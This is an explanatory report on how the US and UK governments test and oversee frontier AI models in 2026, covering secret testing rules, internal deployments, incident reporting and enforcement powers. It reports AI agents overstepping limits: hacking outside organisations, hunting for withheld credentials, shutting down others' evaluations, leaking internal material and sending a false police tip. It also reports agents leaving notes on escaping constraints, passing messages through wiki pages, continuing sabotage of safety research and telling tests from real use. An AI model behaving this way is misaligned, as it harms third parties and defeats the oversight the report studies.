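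Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the system rests on. In response, the government pointed to a 24 May draft of the order, which it is withholding because it includes legal advice. If the system is as voluntary as the White House says, it may not need much authority, since a President can tell officials to accept something a company offers. Allen's objection has more force if companies cannot realistically refuse, because the government would then be controlling product releases without a law that lets it do so.

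To withhold the framework itself, the government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect advice and presidential communications. The national security exemption covers only classified information, so citing it implies that the government now regards at least part of the framework as classified. Courts usually let agencies withhold the advice that led to a decision but not the working rules that resulted, although the presidential privilege is broader. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

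In June, Hickok had predicted that nobody could get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. In its narrowed request, Protect Democracy left out both and asked only for the rules of the system, the partners, the legal basis and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws. It received none of these.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal AI policy. The week before, he had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The chair is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August. The three vice-chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Vice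 President and the Defense Secretary are members.

The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The deadline may be later, because the start date is unclear and the White House was still telling reporters in November that Trump had formally established the force. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

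None of the force's reported tasks is to test models. But the choice of chair matters for testing because American intelligence agencies have wanted a larger part in it. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* notes their interest, citing the Washington Post. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael show the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples of how to manage risk. Both are civilian regulators with statutory powers, and the force has no comparable powers.

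The force is also becoming a point of contact for other parts of government. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in October, partly to work with it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should tell the department's task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges.

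By December, the force's most visible work was on the companies' own controls. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and members of the force met them on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also aimed to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

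An auditor inside the company could see things that a government tester never does. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, and would probably read the report before any official did. In the Associated Press story, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders. When that story appeared in November, the White House had still not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

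### What needs to be secret

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Publication would also let developers train their models on the questions. A list of trusted partners would help a spy steal an unreleased model, since some partners are bound to have weaker security than the developer.

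The government also depends on what companies choose to tell it. A developer that discloses a weakness in its safeguards or a list of its customers wants assurance that competitors won't see the information. If officials could not promise this, companies in a voluntary system would tell them less. Bank examinations are confidential for the same reason.

But although bank ratings are confidential, the handbook that tells examiners how to assign them is public. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for something similar. It accepts that officials should classify details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of "covered model" or the criteria for judging one. Publishing the exact threshold might be harder to justify, because it would tell a hostile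 government something about what the tests measure. Officials could still publish who takes part in a review, how partners qualify and how a company can challenge a decision, without revealing any test questions.

The same article says that the purpose of testing is to have a second party check a company's claims and tell the public whether they hold up. A secret test cannot serve that purpose, so the public loses most of the reassurance that testing could provide. The test can still be useful, because the developer may fix a flaw or the government may patch its own networks before the model comes out.

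It also makes favouritism hard to rule out. If the government delays an Anthropic model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is dangerous or the administration is continuing its dispute with the company. If it approves a competitor's model quickly, people may suspect a political favour. Published criteria would protect honest officials from this suspicion and expose dishonest ones. The concern extends beyond people who want more regulation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction", but told PBS that giving the NSA's Director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

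### Who checks the testers

Congress is the obvious candidate to oversee the testing, but the order requires no summary for it and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office can usually investigate a programme anyway if a committee asks. The NSA's inspector general could also examine how the agency applies the threshold, though most of the resulting report would probably be classified.

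The intelligence committees have a stronger claim to be told because they oversee the NSA, but the agency could describe judging a company's model as network defense rather than an intelligence activity. A committee may have had an unannounced classified briefing. Public evidence weakly suggests that none did. TechRadar described Congress as "in the dark" in September, the month after it had started asking about CAISI's missing reports.

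Congress's position will improve in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. A committee with a subpoena can demand the seven-page framework directly, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to Congress. The President could still claim executive privilege, and the dispute might outlast several generations of models. It is also unclear which committee would take the lead. Some of the incoming chairs have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

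Britain has been more open. In 2026 AISI published detailed results for named American models, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software outside the scope of its test. When models in one of its own tests attacked people on the real internet, AISI published an account within about a week of finding out. CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American model since the White House told it to stop.

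AISI is also accountable to Parliament, to a limited extent. Ministers answer questions about it in both Houses, and its director wrote a letter about Mythos 5.1 of a kind that an American committee would have found useful in August. But the Business and Trade Committee struggled even to arrange a meeting, and neither letters nor ministers' replies let members see the test results that AISI keeps private.

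AISI also publishes by choice, not legal duty, so ministers could tell it to stop, much as Cairncross and his colleagues told CAISI.

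## Do governments see models that are used only inside the company?

Governments see these models only if the developer chooses to show them. Most of the tests described so far took place around a launch, when the company had an almost finished model and a release date. By then its own staff may have been using the model for months.

That earlier period can be the riskier one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. A company can also let an internal model read its private code, change experimental code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Customers complain and journalists investigate when a public model misbehaves, but the company's employees may be the only people who see an internal model misbehave.

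Kwon and Casper trace the gap to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. This works well enough for toasters, but an AI model can help design the next model even if it never leaves the company.

### Why a company might keep its best model

Before there was much evidence about internal models, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that they were a cause for concern. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

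They argue that a model able to do AI research may earn a developer more by speeding up the next model than by serving customers, because AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff. Releasing the model would also let competitors use it and learn from it. A company in the lead therefore has reason to delay a release, and might never release some of the models it uses internally.

The danger comes from the code, computing power and permission to run experiments that such a model needs to do AI research. If it secretly pursued a goal of its own, it could use them to influence how the company trained and tested its successor. The company might not notice, and a government that did not know about the model would have no reason to ask. Stix and colleagues also worried that a few people in charge of such a model could gain a great deal of power unobserved.

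In 2025, Stix and colleagues had only a few examples of long internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech tool, more than a year before making it available. These examples show that delays happen, but they are weak evidence that companies hold models back to get ahead. OpenAI had used an early version of Voice Engine for safety research, which the researchers called commendable. They also acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what internal models had permission to do.

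The evidence that companies rely on internal models is now much better. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, collected figures the companies had published themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every day of human work. Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which staff read about 50.

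Pistillo and colleagues warn that developers are handing over AI research to agents in stages, first the work, then the checking and finally the decisions. Their evidence is stronger for the first two stages than for the third. To show that decisions about safety and deployment are passing to agents, their summary cites Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. But "leads" means that people still supervise the work and approve the results, and they write later in the report that humans still make the important go or no-go decisions. Apollo has tested both companies' monitoring systems, so it could gain work if governments required more outside checks.

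Their point about visibility still holds. The safety documents that companies publish describe one model at the time of its release, and contain little about how the company organises its research or how much of that research agents now do. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that outside testing mostly happens before a release and through the same sort of connection a customer would use. They want evaluators to work inside the companies.

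Even a willing developer might find it hard to say which model a government should test, because a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools. Customers, by contrast, need a version that stays the same from week to week. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem for regulators, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". New state and EU rules on internal use ease this problem a little. California, for example, requires summaries of the risks but not the underlying test data.

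### What "unreleased" and "under development" cover

Two official phrases suggest that American testers can already reach internal models. Both allow this, but neither requires it.

NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had evaluated some models "that remain unreleased". CAISI's agreements allow testing before a model is publicly available, which would include a model used only inside the company, if the developer offers it. But the phrase would also fit a model due out the following week and, arguably, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by then given to selected partners but not to the public.

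NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still uses the word "commercial", so the office's change of name did not settle whether its work extends beyond commercial systems.

The other phrase comes from Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework that lets developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" are good enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models. This wording doesn't depend on a release, so a company could ask about a half-trained model or one it plans to use only internally. Because the benchmark is classified, the company would presumably have to let someone with clearance run it on the model, which means giving some access. "Under development" would be a poor description of a finished model that already runs agents throughout the company, but this would matter only to a developer looking for a reason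 not to ask.

The order's 30 days of access depend on a release, because they come before the date when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. If the developer plans no release, the 30 days never start. The order does not forbid the developer from showing officials the model anyway, perhaps under its agreement with CAISI.

The order would not help officials who wanted to insist on seeing these models. Its clause ruling out compulsory licensing covers the "development" of new models as well as their release. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the system.

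### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff were the main users of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company released it to partners on 7 April 2026. Anthropic published an unusually full account of that period.

Early signs of the model's abilities worried Anthropic enough that it held the model back from wide internal use for 24 hours, which it had not done before. A team of its alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick checks at once. They tested the model on a week of real coding requests from inside the company and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent goals that conflicted with the company's, and staff began using the model on 24 February. Anthropic's account of the review mentions no outside testers.

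A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down all the similar evaluations that other people were running. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Others searched a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately not given them.

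Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first started using these versions. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model. The company then changed the training and said the final version was greatly improved.

It is much harder to establish what access either government had during those weeks. Anthropic wrote that it gave the model to outside groups for testing, "including government organizations", but did not name them or say when they got access.

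AISI was very probably one of them. Anthropic described a tester's simulated attack on a corporate network that no earlier model had finished, which fits AISI's exercise The Last Ones. The passage also uses the British spelling "defences" in a document that otherwise uses American spelling, though a private British tester would spell it the same way. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says that AISI had early access, without giving a date. IT Pro says AISI got access at the April launch, and calls the model Mythos 5. AISI published its results on 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). That was six days after the launch, which would have been fast if testing had only started then. A minister later told the Lords that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos models before release.

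There is less evidence about the United States. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that briefings for both governments accompanied the announcement, but officials can be briefed on a model without having access to it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | UK access | US access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 24 February | Anthropic's 24-hour review | Unknown | Unknown |
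| 24 February | Wide internal use begins | Unknown | Unknown |
| By 7 April | Unnamed government organisations have tested the model | Very probable, start date unknown | Possible, no agency named |
| 7 April | Limited release to partners | Briefing reported | Briefing reported |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its results | Confirmed | Unknown |
| 5 May | NIST mentions tests of unreleased models | Confirmed | Possible, no model named |

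Executive Order 14409 did not exist until June. If it had applied to this release, and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after wide internal use began. The government might have received it earlier if the order's "trusted partners" included the outside pilot users who tried some of the early versions, but Anthropic did not say when those users started. For GPT-4, the same 30 days would have covered only the last month of the six that the model spent inside OpenAI.

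Access from the first day might not have been enough either. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses that it monitored internally. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. The test would also have to resemble the long, messy jobs that staff gave the model, and Anthropic found that its own tests did not resemble them closely enough. A government would have learned more about this behaviour from the company's records of internal use than from a few weeks with the model.

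### Three models at OpenAI

OpenAI has paused internal use of a long-horizon model, designed to work on a task for a long time without help, after incidents involving it. It is unclear whether any government had access to the model before or after the pause. The important decision was about use inside the company, so testing scheduled by counting back from a release would not have happened at the right time. The federal duty to report security incidents, announced in October, might now cover a similar case, depending on how officials define a security incident. A report after the event would still not give officials access to the model.

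The second model was better publicised. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. The same model produced its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents on that problem for 88 hours, generating 130 billion tokens. They estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read all of that output.

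Governments, like everyone else, could therefore see some of what this model had produced, but it is again unclear whether any government could test it. Skill at mathematics would not make it a covered frontier model. The manuscripts also reveal little about what a government would most want to know, such as what else OpenAI used the model for and what permissions it had.

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. The planned launch makes government access more likely in this case than in the other two, because the order's 30-day period could have begun before OpenAI shelved the model, but nothing reported so far confirms that it did. AISI's reported results from its Zero Energy test are for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6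 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they do not show that AISI had access to GPT-6.1 Astra.

The order does not cover what happens when a developer cancels a release. If officials already had the model, they might have to return it, or they might be able to keep testing it. OpenAI could also keep using a shelved model internally, but it is unclear whether it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Early checkpoints, later releases and leaks

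Testers sometimes get a model well before it is finished. Anthropic gave one unnamed outside tester two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The tester examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if the company used it as a research agent, a danger specific to internal use. The model never did so unprompted. When the tester gave it a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, the earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and the later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

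This shows that outsiders can usefully study internal risks, and that a finished model may look better than the one staff had been using. But testers only see how a checkpoint behaves in tests. When asked to tell these tests from real use, Mythos Preview was right up to 78 per cent of the time, so it might have behaved better because it recognised them. The tester did not see the few dozen incidents, which happened during ordinary work at Anthropic. A company that shares one model also does not have to share the next. In September Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, and it is not known whether any government received a checkpoint of the three OpenAI models.

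Another reply is that a government only has to wait, because the public version usually arrives soon afterwards and closely resembles the internal one. This is fairly convincing as far as a model's abilities are concerned. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the newer model can presumably do most of what the older one could. AISI could also at least try Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on the same day as Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

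The case for waiting to test the public version is much less convincing for behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and would have tried to correct that before releasing a successor. With Mythos Preview, the worst incidents came from versions that Anthropic later retrained, so a tester who waited for the final version would have tested a better-behaved model. The internal model may also have helped to build the next one by the time a public version appears.

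Two copies of the same model can also do very different jobs. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a publicly available model as internally deployed if the company uses it for sensitive work such as training or evaluating other models. A government could test the public copy thoroughly and still not know that another copy had permission to alter the next model's training data.

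The objection about leaks is harder to answer. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model is another target for spies, and even the news that a new model exists can help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a company's safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them, and that news of a company putting more computing power into internal research could push rivals to do the same. They recommend publishing short summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders over secure channels.

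Confidential testing by outsiders can work. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But confidentiality also lets a company decide how much anyone learns. Pistillo and colleagues describe METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as the most extensive independent assessment so far, yet most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

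The risk of leaks matters less when people outside the company already have the model, or when the government wants only information about it. Anthropic had shared early versions of Mythos Preview with outside pilot users, so giving access to a few cleared officials would have added little risk. Doing the same with GPT-6.1 Astra would have added more if nobody outside OpenAI had it. However, a company can tell officials that a model exists, what staff use it for and what has gone wrong without giving them access. OpenAI had already said publicly that the mathematics model existed.

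## Do governments see what a model does after it has been tested?

Governments mostly see what the developer tells them. CAISI's agreements provide for some assessment after a model's release, but NIST has not said that CAISI can read a company's records of what its models do. The companies themselves don't always know what their models have done. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took days to months to notice that their agents had misused other organisations' websites and computer systems. A government that relies on the company to report such incidents can learn of them sooner only from a victim or another outsider.

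### Why one test goes stale

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and a set amount of time. The developer may later train the model further, which can add skills or weaken its refusals. The developer may also let the model work for longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test took 15.4 hours, so a tester who stopped every run at 15 hours would have recorded at least half as failures.

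New tools can change what a model does as much as new skills can. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic thinks it was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The same words would have been harmless fiction in a chat window, but this model could submit forms on live websites. A test of whether it could hack or help make a weapon would not have predicted the problem. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, without changing the models themselves.

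Developers also combine models into larger systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) notes that some agent systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. These agents can affect one another in ways that a test of a single agent would miss. OpenAI found that its models had used public wiki pages as shared message boards, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. In another case, an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Government testers who start each run in a clean simulation would not see what a model does when it finds such notes.

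Testers cannot repeat a month of testing every time a developer changes something, so they need to be told about important changes or see enough of the model's ordinary use to notice when its behaviour changes.

### What "post-deployment assessment" might mean

NIST used this phrase in its May announcement about the CAISI agreements but did not define it. It could mean running the usual tests on the public version of a model, which would require little from the company beyond the access a customer gets. It could also mean studying what the model does in real use, which would require the company's records. The announcement does not mention usage logs, alerts from the company's monitoring systems, or a duty to tell CAISI when a model changes. The agreements' general aim of sharing information might cover all or none of these.

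CAISI has probably done some work after release. NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations follows a sentence about testing before and after release, so it may include both kinds.

AISI also tests models that are already public, as it did with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. But the requests to developers that it has described are mostly for what it needs to run tests. Its work on companies' internal monitors can show whether a monitor would raise an alarm, but AISI would need to see the monitor's alerts to know which alarms it had raised.

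Privacy is a good reason not to give a government all users' conversations with a chatbot, and Anthropic avoided doing so when it built its nuclear classifier. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold records of a company's own evaluations and research, during which most of the known incidents of 2026 took place. Those records may contain trade secrets, but CAISI and AISI already handle them when they test unreleased models.

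### Four incidents and who heard about them

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed | When a government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 18–20 July | By about 20 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent opens files on an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | 10 September | By October |
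| Anthropic agents submit US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8–9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | 9 October |

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, without their usual guardrails, in what it believed was an isolated environment. One agent first tried to escape around 9 July, according to the Reuters story *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people share, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had hacked it, OpenAI had not yet realised that the system was its own. Staff found clues in OpenAI's logs that weekend.

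Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, gave Reuters the dates of the intrusion and of the first contact between the companies, speaking on the record. Much of the rest comes from unnamed people. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The US government may therefore have first heard about the hack from Hugging Face, which could not yet say whose agent was responsible. OpenAI later said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard that gave no date for the first contact.

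Even a prompt report from OpenAI might have misled officials, because the company at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. MeriTalk reported that by 25 September OpenAI had concluded that its models were resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and that an internal-only research model had done most to drive the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but a government that had tested only that model would have known little about the research model.

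The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to reach a government. Between ten and fourteen weeks passed before the Australian government received a report. OpenAI may have taken most of that time to notice what its agent had done, or it may have noticed early and been slow to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help with the first problem, and a reporting deadline would help with the second. By late September OpenAI was searching its records for similar activity and had notified dozens of outside organisations, including governments and public agencies.

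The visa incident was less serious in its effects. Anthropic's agents used a public form on the State Department's website to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them and said nobody had breached its systems, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on Axios.

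Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirms that some of its models' unintended actions involved government websites, but does not name the agencies. In one case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The visa form could be either of these. Both cases look more like mistakes than attacks, and Anthropic called their real-world impact minimal.

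The Philadelphia police also suffered little harm, because their system had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They were right to judge the delay separately from the harm, since Anthropic would presumably have taken just as long to notice a more convincing tip.

### Did the testing institutes find out through testing?

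Nobody has credited a government test with uncovering any of these incidents. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records. CAISI or AISI testing would have been unlikely to find them, since the agents were working inside OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

It is harder to say when CAISI or AISI heard about the incidents. OpenAI's "other government authorities" could include CAISI. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, so CAISI would have heard only if somebody passed the news on. The published accounts of these notices do not mention AISI. In the summer's best-documented case of an institute learning about an incident directly, AISI's own live-internet test went wrong and AISI had to tell OpenAI.

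The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, may have learned of some incidents because it was a victim of them. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's models had affected Commerce, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* names the Census Bureau, which is part of Commerce. It also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, had recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI. Transluce had no access to OpenAI's records, but it saw something that a reporting system would depend on OpenAI to disclose.

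### Clayton's plan for incident reports

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, its tasks included reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures. They also included recommending better ways to respond, including by using powers the government already has, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

The force made its first demands five days later, after Anthropic contacted it about the visa forms and other cases. It said that companies must disclose incidents involving their models without delay, help the affected organisations and take quick corrective action. It also wanted Anthropic to be fully open with the public and provide redress to those affected. However, TVN24, citing Axios, reported that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

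A week after that statement, CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, including telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In a television interview the next day, Clayton said people wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He described plans for a process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses. He also cited the visa forms as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. If mandatory reporting was still under consideration on 17 October, the requirement of the 9th was probably closer to a strong demand than a settled legal duty.

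The agencies' document is more useful for its definitions. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. An incident can happen during training, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This definition would cover much of what companies now keep to themselves, such as the case in which the early version of Mythos Preview shut down other researchers' evaluations.

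The document also defines a near-miss as a case where no control incident happened but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Reports of near-misses might have given the government some warning in July. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had found the notes on escaping constraints before the Hugging Face attack, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the attack. Still, an official who read such a report might have asked whether the next hacking test was properly isolated.

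The definition excludes cases in which a criminal tells an agent to break into a network or hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agent is then following somebody's instructions. Governments would need other reports to learn about such misuse. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now a company could decide that 20 unfinished visa forms are too trivial to count. The Philadelphia tip is also a borderline case, because Haiku 4.5's instructions did not forbid it to submit forms, though a ban on inventing evidence in a homicide case was presumably implicit.

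There has been little public sign of progress since October. The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November, but according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is concerned with foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, not with companies' reports about their own agents. Clayton's group may be drafting rules in private ahead of its report to Trump.

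### Reporting and inspection

The White House's statement about Anthropic shows how much officials relied on the company. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the White House said "the company informed us" that the events were in the past and that nothing similar was still happening. Anthropic may well have been right, but the statement does not mention any check by the government.

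Under a reporting system, the company has to notice an event, recognise that it matters and then tell the right people. A legal duty to report mainly speeds up the last step. If Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa forms on the day it found them, the department would have heard a couple of weeks earlier at most. The form from May had already gone unnoticed for about four months when Anthropic found it.

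Companies also tend to look harder for incidents after another company has disclosed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began a large review of its hacking tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The review found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find it, and Anthropic might not have searched its own records that month.

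An inspector can look for problems the company hasn't noticed. Like a bank examiner, an inspector can choose which records to look at, question staff and check whether the company's account fits the evidence. They might also find that the company noticed a problem but wrongly judged it unimportant.

This would be hard work at the scale of a frontier developer. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). If each incident took place in a single run, an inspector who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one. By September the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four hacking evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).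 Anthropic still did not find the visa forms until later that month.

Inspectors would therefore need the company's search tools and its monitors' alerts as well as the transcripts. They could then search for incidents the company had not thought to look for, and plant a record of a fake incident to see whether the company's monitors caught it. They might still miss things, as AISI did for three days in July when it was running the test itself.

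Anthropic has allowed an outsider to do something like this, under an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. This is much closer to inspection than anything NIST has described in CAISI's agreements, but it is temporary, whereas an embedded evaluator would have standing access. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to any extension.

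## Can a government act on what its testers find?

Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a company from releasing a model, but other parts of the US government have more power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had launched three days earlier. It did so under export control law, which is unrelated to the testing arrangements.

After a bad test result, a government could advise the developer to change the model, and the developer could accept that there is a problem and fix it, or ignore the advice. The government could also limit who gets the model or order the developer to stop offering it.

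| Possible response | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the developer may ignore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fix the developer accepts | Yes | Possible, but not mentioned | Yes |
| A limit on who gets the model | None announced | Only with the developer's cooperation | No |
| An order to stop | None announced | No | No |

Advice can be enough when the company agrees there is a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the flaws that government testers found in 2025 because they wanted safer products. But if a company thinks the testers are exaggerating, officials have no obvious next step under the testing arrangements.

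### What section 3(c) rules out

This limit is explicit in section 3(c) of the order, as published by the White House. Nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Licensing would require a company to get official permission to operate, and preclearance would require officials to approve each model before its release. Section 3 contains the NSA's benchmark and the 30 days of government access, so officials cannot use either as a legal basis for making a company wait.

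But the word "construed" limits the clause to the interpretation of section 3. The clause doesn't prohibit licensing under other laws, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power it already had.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

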